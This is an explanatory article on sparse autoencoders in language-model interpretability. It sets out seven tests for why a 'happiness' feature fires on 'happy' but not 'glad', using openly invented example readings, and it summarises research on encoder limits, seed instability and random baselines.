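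Suppose the decoder directions for happiness, formal language and news are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). A formal word for happiness combines happiness at strength 2.5 with formal language at strength 4, which gives the vector (0.1, 3.2). If the encoder uses the direction (1, 0) for happiness, the score is 0.1, because formal language contributes −2.4 and cancels nearly all of the 2.5 from happiness. This is below the earlier threshold of 1.6, so the happiness feature does not fire.

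A search over combinations of features would find the right answer. Using the formal-language feature alone leaves a squared error of 4, and adding the happiness feature removes it. With the earlier penalty of 2.56 per active feature, adding the happiness feature lowers the total loss by 1.44.

Training could avoid this miss by tilting the encoder to (1, 0.75), which gives the formal word a score of 2.5. But a text that combines happiness at strength 2.5 with news at strength 2 has the vector (2.5, −2), and the tilted encoder gives it a score of only 1.0. When there are more features than dimensions, correcting for one overlap can create an error elsewhere.

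O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this limit in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. "Amortisation" means learning one quick calculation for all inputs instead of searching for the best features each time, and the gap is the accuracy this loses. If a space holds more features than it has dimensions and at least two can be active together, a one-step encoder can't recover every combination, even under conditions where a search can. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for features that are either present or absent. When two features' directions partly overlap, no single weighted sum can always give the exact probability that one of the features is present, because evidence for one changes how much of the vector is left for the other to account for.

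The proofs show that errors must occur for some vectors, but not how often they occur on real words. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that searching for features while learning the dictionary matched the true activations more than 10 per cent better than an SAE did. When they replaced the usual encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 small with one with an extra layer, the median score on an automated interpretability test rose from about 0.6 to 0.83. An iterative search did no better than the SAE, though they had not optimised it for a model of that size. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

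Other experiments suggest that a better encoder alone would recover little. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) replaced the encoders of Gemma Scope SAEs with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best combination of features, while keeping the decoders and the number of active features the same. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 per cent. Gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best combination, but *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats it as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could achieve. Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of missed words, though, because a search could switch the happiness feature on for a few words without changing the average error much.

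Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the dictionary is the main problem. They trained SAEs on artificial data and tested them on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. A search that used the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly, but the same search with an SAE's dictionary did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of the learned directions were wrong. Klindt co-wrote both this paper and the earlier proof, so the later paper refines the first argument without withdrawing it.

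On Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared a TopK SAE with a method that searches both during and after training. Across eight datasets, classifiers trained on the search method's features were 95.8 per cent accurate, compared with 94.6 per cent for those trained on the SAE's. The datasets cover topics, professions, sentiment and languages, so they don't measure whether a search would activate a happiness feature on "glad". If the learned happiness direction leans towards "happy", a search with the same dictionary may miss "glad" too.

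## How can one find the cause in a particular case?

When a feature misses "glad", its activation is zero whatever the cause, so the activation alone doesn't show whether the language model itself represents "happy" and "glad" differently or the SAE splits a meaning that the model represents as one. If the difference is in the model, most good SAEs for that layer should show it. If it comes from the SAE, another SAE might put both words under one feature.

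Seven tests help to find the cause, and an invented example, with made-up readings throughout, shows how they fit together. A JumpReLU SAE on a middle layer has a feature labeled "happiness" with a threshold of 1.6. The feature fires on "happy" in "She was happy to hear the news" but not on "glad" when it replaces "happy".

### Contexts, scores and spellings

The first test is to put both words into a few hundred sentences where either fits. Other near-synonyms and an unrelated word, such as "ready", go into the same sentences for comparison.

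| Word | Sentences in which the feature fires | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| happy | 92% | 2.4 |
| delighted | 84% | 2.2 |
| pleased | 79% | 2.0 |
| glad | 9% | 0.7 |
| ready | 1% | −0.2 |

The feature fires on three of the four near-synonyms, so its label is roughly right and "glad" is an exception. If it had fired only on "happy", the label would have been too broad. If it had fired on "glad" in half the sentences, the next step would be to find out what those sentences have in common.

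The second test is to check the feature's score before the cutoff, which is in the table's last column. If the average for "glad" had been 1.5, the feature would have narrowly missed the word in many sentences. The average was 0.7, so a slightly lower threshold would rarely have helped. In a TopK SAE, the feature's rank matters too.

The third test varies the word's form by using "Glad", "GLAD" and "glad" without a preceding space, and by forcing the tokeniser to split "glad" and "happy" into pieces. In this case, the feature doesn't fire on any form of "glad" but still fires on the last piece of a split "happy", so tokenisation is an unlikely cause. Rarity is also unlikely, because "glad" is a common word.

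### Is the meaning there at "glad"?

The fourth test is to train a linear probe to recognise happiness in the model's activation vectors. The training examples include many words for happiness and many for other things, but not "glad", because the probe could otherwise learn to recognise that specific word. If the probe then detects happiness at "glad", the model's activation vector there represents at least some of what "glad" shares with the other words for happiness.

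The probe also helps to explain the feature's score. If $p$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$w \cdot x + b = (w \cdot p)(p \cdot x) + r$$

The first part comes from happiness, and $r$ is everything else that affects the score, including the offset. Suppose $w \cdot p$ is 1.

| | Happiness part | Rest ($r$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "happy" | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
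| "glad", as measured | 1.9 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| "glad", if the model represented less happiness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last two rows have the same score but different causes. In the measured case, the model represents happiness almost as strongly at "glad" as at "happy", and the encoder lowers the score because of something else in the vector. In the alternative, the model itself treats the words differently.

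The fifth test is to look for other features that are active on "glad" and have decoder directions similar to the happiness feature's. Similarity alone can mislead, as it would have with the "short" feature that absorbed "starts with S". A better measure is the feature's activation multiplied by its decoder's component along $p$. Here, one feature fires on "glad" in 97 per cent of the sentences and rarely on other words. With an activation of 6 and a component of 0.3, it contributes 1.8 of the 1.9 units of happiness at "glad", so the evidence now points to absorption.

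A gap between a probe and a feature is common even in data that suit SAEs perfectly. *SynthSAEBench* builds its artificial vectors from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions and arranges most of these directions in trees. A narrow feature can be active only when its parent is, and two narrow features with the same parent can't be active together. This resembles the way "happy" and "glad" fall under the broader meaning of happiness.

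The benchmark tested five SAE designs, each with 4,096 features, by treating every SAE feature as a detector for the known feature it most resembled. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent known features averaged 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, and the two averages don't cover exactly the same features. But the known features were linear by construction, so curved or otherwise unusual representations can't have caused the SAEs' errors.

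Results on the same benchmark suggest caution about replacing the encoder with a search. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to explain what remains of the vector, had the best reconstruction but were poor at detecting the known features. When the known directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the vector better but got worse at detecting the features. A search may therefore activate the happiness feature at "glad" because this reduces reconstruction error, whether or not the feature's meaning is present.

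### Does another SAE miss the same word?

The sixth test retrains the SAE with a different random seed, which sets its starting numbers, and with other dictionary sizes. The language model stays the same, so a division that appears in some runs but not others must come from the SAE.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features reappear when an SAE is trained with a different random seed. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7.

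Two SAEs trained on the same model and data, but with different random seeds, shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the others. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries and a higher k (the number of features active per token), and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

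Features without a match were often easy to interpret; one, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. One matched feature, with a similarity of 0.97, responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", so some groups of related words do recur. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, because raising k reduces absorption but also reduced the overlap.

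Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs) and 10 per cent were unstable (at most 5 per cent). In JumpReLU SAEs, only 3 to 5 per cent were unstable.

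The stable features included ones for single words, "tight synonym clusters" and broader concepts. The unstable ones mostly responded to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those of stable features. So a happiness feature that covers several near-synonyms would probably have a counterpart in most runs.

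One-to-one matching also understates how much unstable features have in common across runs. As a group, they occupy nearly the same region of the activation space each time, but each run divides the region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

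In the earlier circle example, two runs on the same model vectors could produce features that respond to near-synonyms differently. Suppose "happy" lies at 30 degrees and "glad" at 50, and a feature fires on anything within 37 degrees of its direction. The feature fires on "happy" but not "glad" if a run places it at 0 degrees, and on both if a run places it at 40 degrees.

Anyone who repeats the training for this test needs to check which words activate the matched feature, as well as its decoder direction, because absorption mainly changes the encoder. For example, two runs could each have a happiness feature with nearly the same decoder direction, but only one of those features might fail to activate on "glad".

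In the invented case, eight of ten new SAEs have a matching feature, which fires on "glad" in three runs but not in the other five. The matching feature fires on "glad" in a dictionary of 4,096 features, but on neither "glad" nor "pleased" in a dictionary of 262,000. These results suggest that the SAE created the division. Even if the feature had failed to fire on "glad" in all ten runs, the cause could still have been absorption, because the training loss favours it in every run.

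The repeat runs also need different seeds and enough data. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared seed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one BatchTopK design for Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. A rerun could therefore lose the happiness feature simply because its training was too short.

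### What changes in the model's output?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the seventh test changes the features and measures the effect on the model's output. The useful interventions are to switch off the happiness feature at "happy", switch off the "glad" feature at "glad", and add the happiness feature at "glad". Switching off the happiness feature at "glad" would change nothing, because it is already off there.

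Measuring the effect of removing a feature requires a control, because removing any active feature changes the vector. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) paired each test feature with a control feature of matched size that fired at the same position. Only the test features had decoder directions that favoured a coherent group of tokens. Across 16 sets of tests on two models, removing the test feature changed the score of its main token more than removing the control did in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the test features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Selection explains part of the gap, because Liu and Deng chose test features that should affect the token they measured.

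For "happy" and "glad", a suitable measure is how much more likely "smiled" is than "frowned", according to the model, as the next word after "She was happy to hear the news and". The invented readings show how much each change lowers this measure.

| Change | Fall in preference for "smiled" |
|---|---|
| Happiness feature off at "happy" | 0.9 |
| "Glad" feature off at "glad" | 0.8 |
| Control feature off at "glad" | 0.1 |
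| "Glad" feature off, happiness feature added at "glad" | 0.2 |

Adding the happiness feature makes up for most of what the "glad" feature contributed. The model therefore seems to use the same happiness direction after both words, whichever SAE feature represents it. If adding the feature had made no difference after "glad" but a large difference after "happy", the model would probably be processing the words differently.

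This test can show whether a feature's contribution matters, but not why the feature fires, because the intervention does not involve the encoder. Small effects are also hard to interpret. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on two measures. The first was how well a feature's decoder direction matched the tokens that activated it, and the second was how much amplifying the feature raised the probability of the tokens its decoder direction promotes. Few features scored high on both. High scores on the first measure occurred mainly in the early layers, and high scores on the second mainly in the late layers. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

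One early-layer feature fired on "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Adding a feature for "happy" could likewise make the model write "birthday" instead of a more cheerful sentence. The invented feature is in a middle layer, so if changing it had no immediate effect, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

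### Readings with two possible causes

Several of these tests can give the same reading for different reasons.

| Reading | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The score on "glad" is just below the cutoff | The model represents less happiness there, or the encoder underestimates it | Compare the probe's reading on both words |
| Another feature carries happiness at "glad" | Splitting or absorption | Try other near-synonyms: with absorption, the broad feature still fires on most of them |
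| The feature misses a rare word that the tokeniser splits | Tokenisation or rarity | Split a common near-synonym artificially |
| The matched feature skips "glad" in every run | A difference in the model or repeated absorption | Use the probe, then a narrower dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE |
| The feature at "happy" has little effect on the output | The model doesn't use it, or only later layers do | Measure the effect on later layers as well as on the next word |

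Splitting and an overly broad label can also occur together, but in the invented case, the feature covers "delighted" and "pleased" well, which is evidence against both.

### What random networks and random SAEs can produce

Convincing features can also appear in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They scored automatic labels for 100 features from each SAE. The scores for trained and random versions were often similar, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared.

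In the trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in the random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. A clear feature for "happy" that does not respond to "glad" is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to distinguish the words, because an SAE can find such a feature wherever each word has a consistent vector.

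A feature that covers "happy", "delighted" and "pleased" is harder to explain this way, but the random version that kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else would be a useful control. If an SAE for that version also grouped those three words and left out "glad", the grouping could come from the token vectors alone. The seed test also helps, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although descriptions of the features could still score highly.

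Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Explained variance" is the share of the variation in the vectors that the SAE reconstructs. "Probing" is how accurately the single best feature recognises a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" is how well the features can be used to change one fact without changing others.

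| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs on the standard tests. But their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline in the table is close to the trained SAE on all three measures. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

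The second row is also less random than it sounds. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some other useful direction, and the encoder could learn freely. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, while the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

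Their harsher test, on artificial data, had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more frequent than others. Three designs, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining 71 per cent of the variance, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. But with so many features in so few dimensions, a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a similarity of roughly 0.35, compared with about 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, so the low recovery rates may not apply to real models.

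The random baselines also point to a problem with choosing one feature out of tens of thousands. Some feature will fit "happiness" fairly well by chance, and it may also miss "glad" by chance. Someone could pick the best happiness feature from an SAE with a random encoder and test it on the same few hundred sentences. If it also fired on most of the near-synonyms and missed one, the original pattern would need no special explanation.
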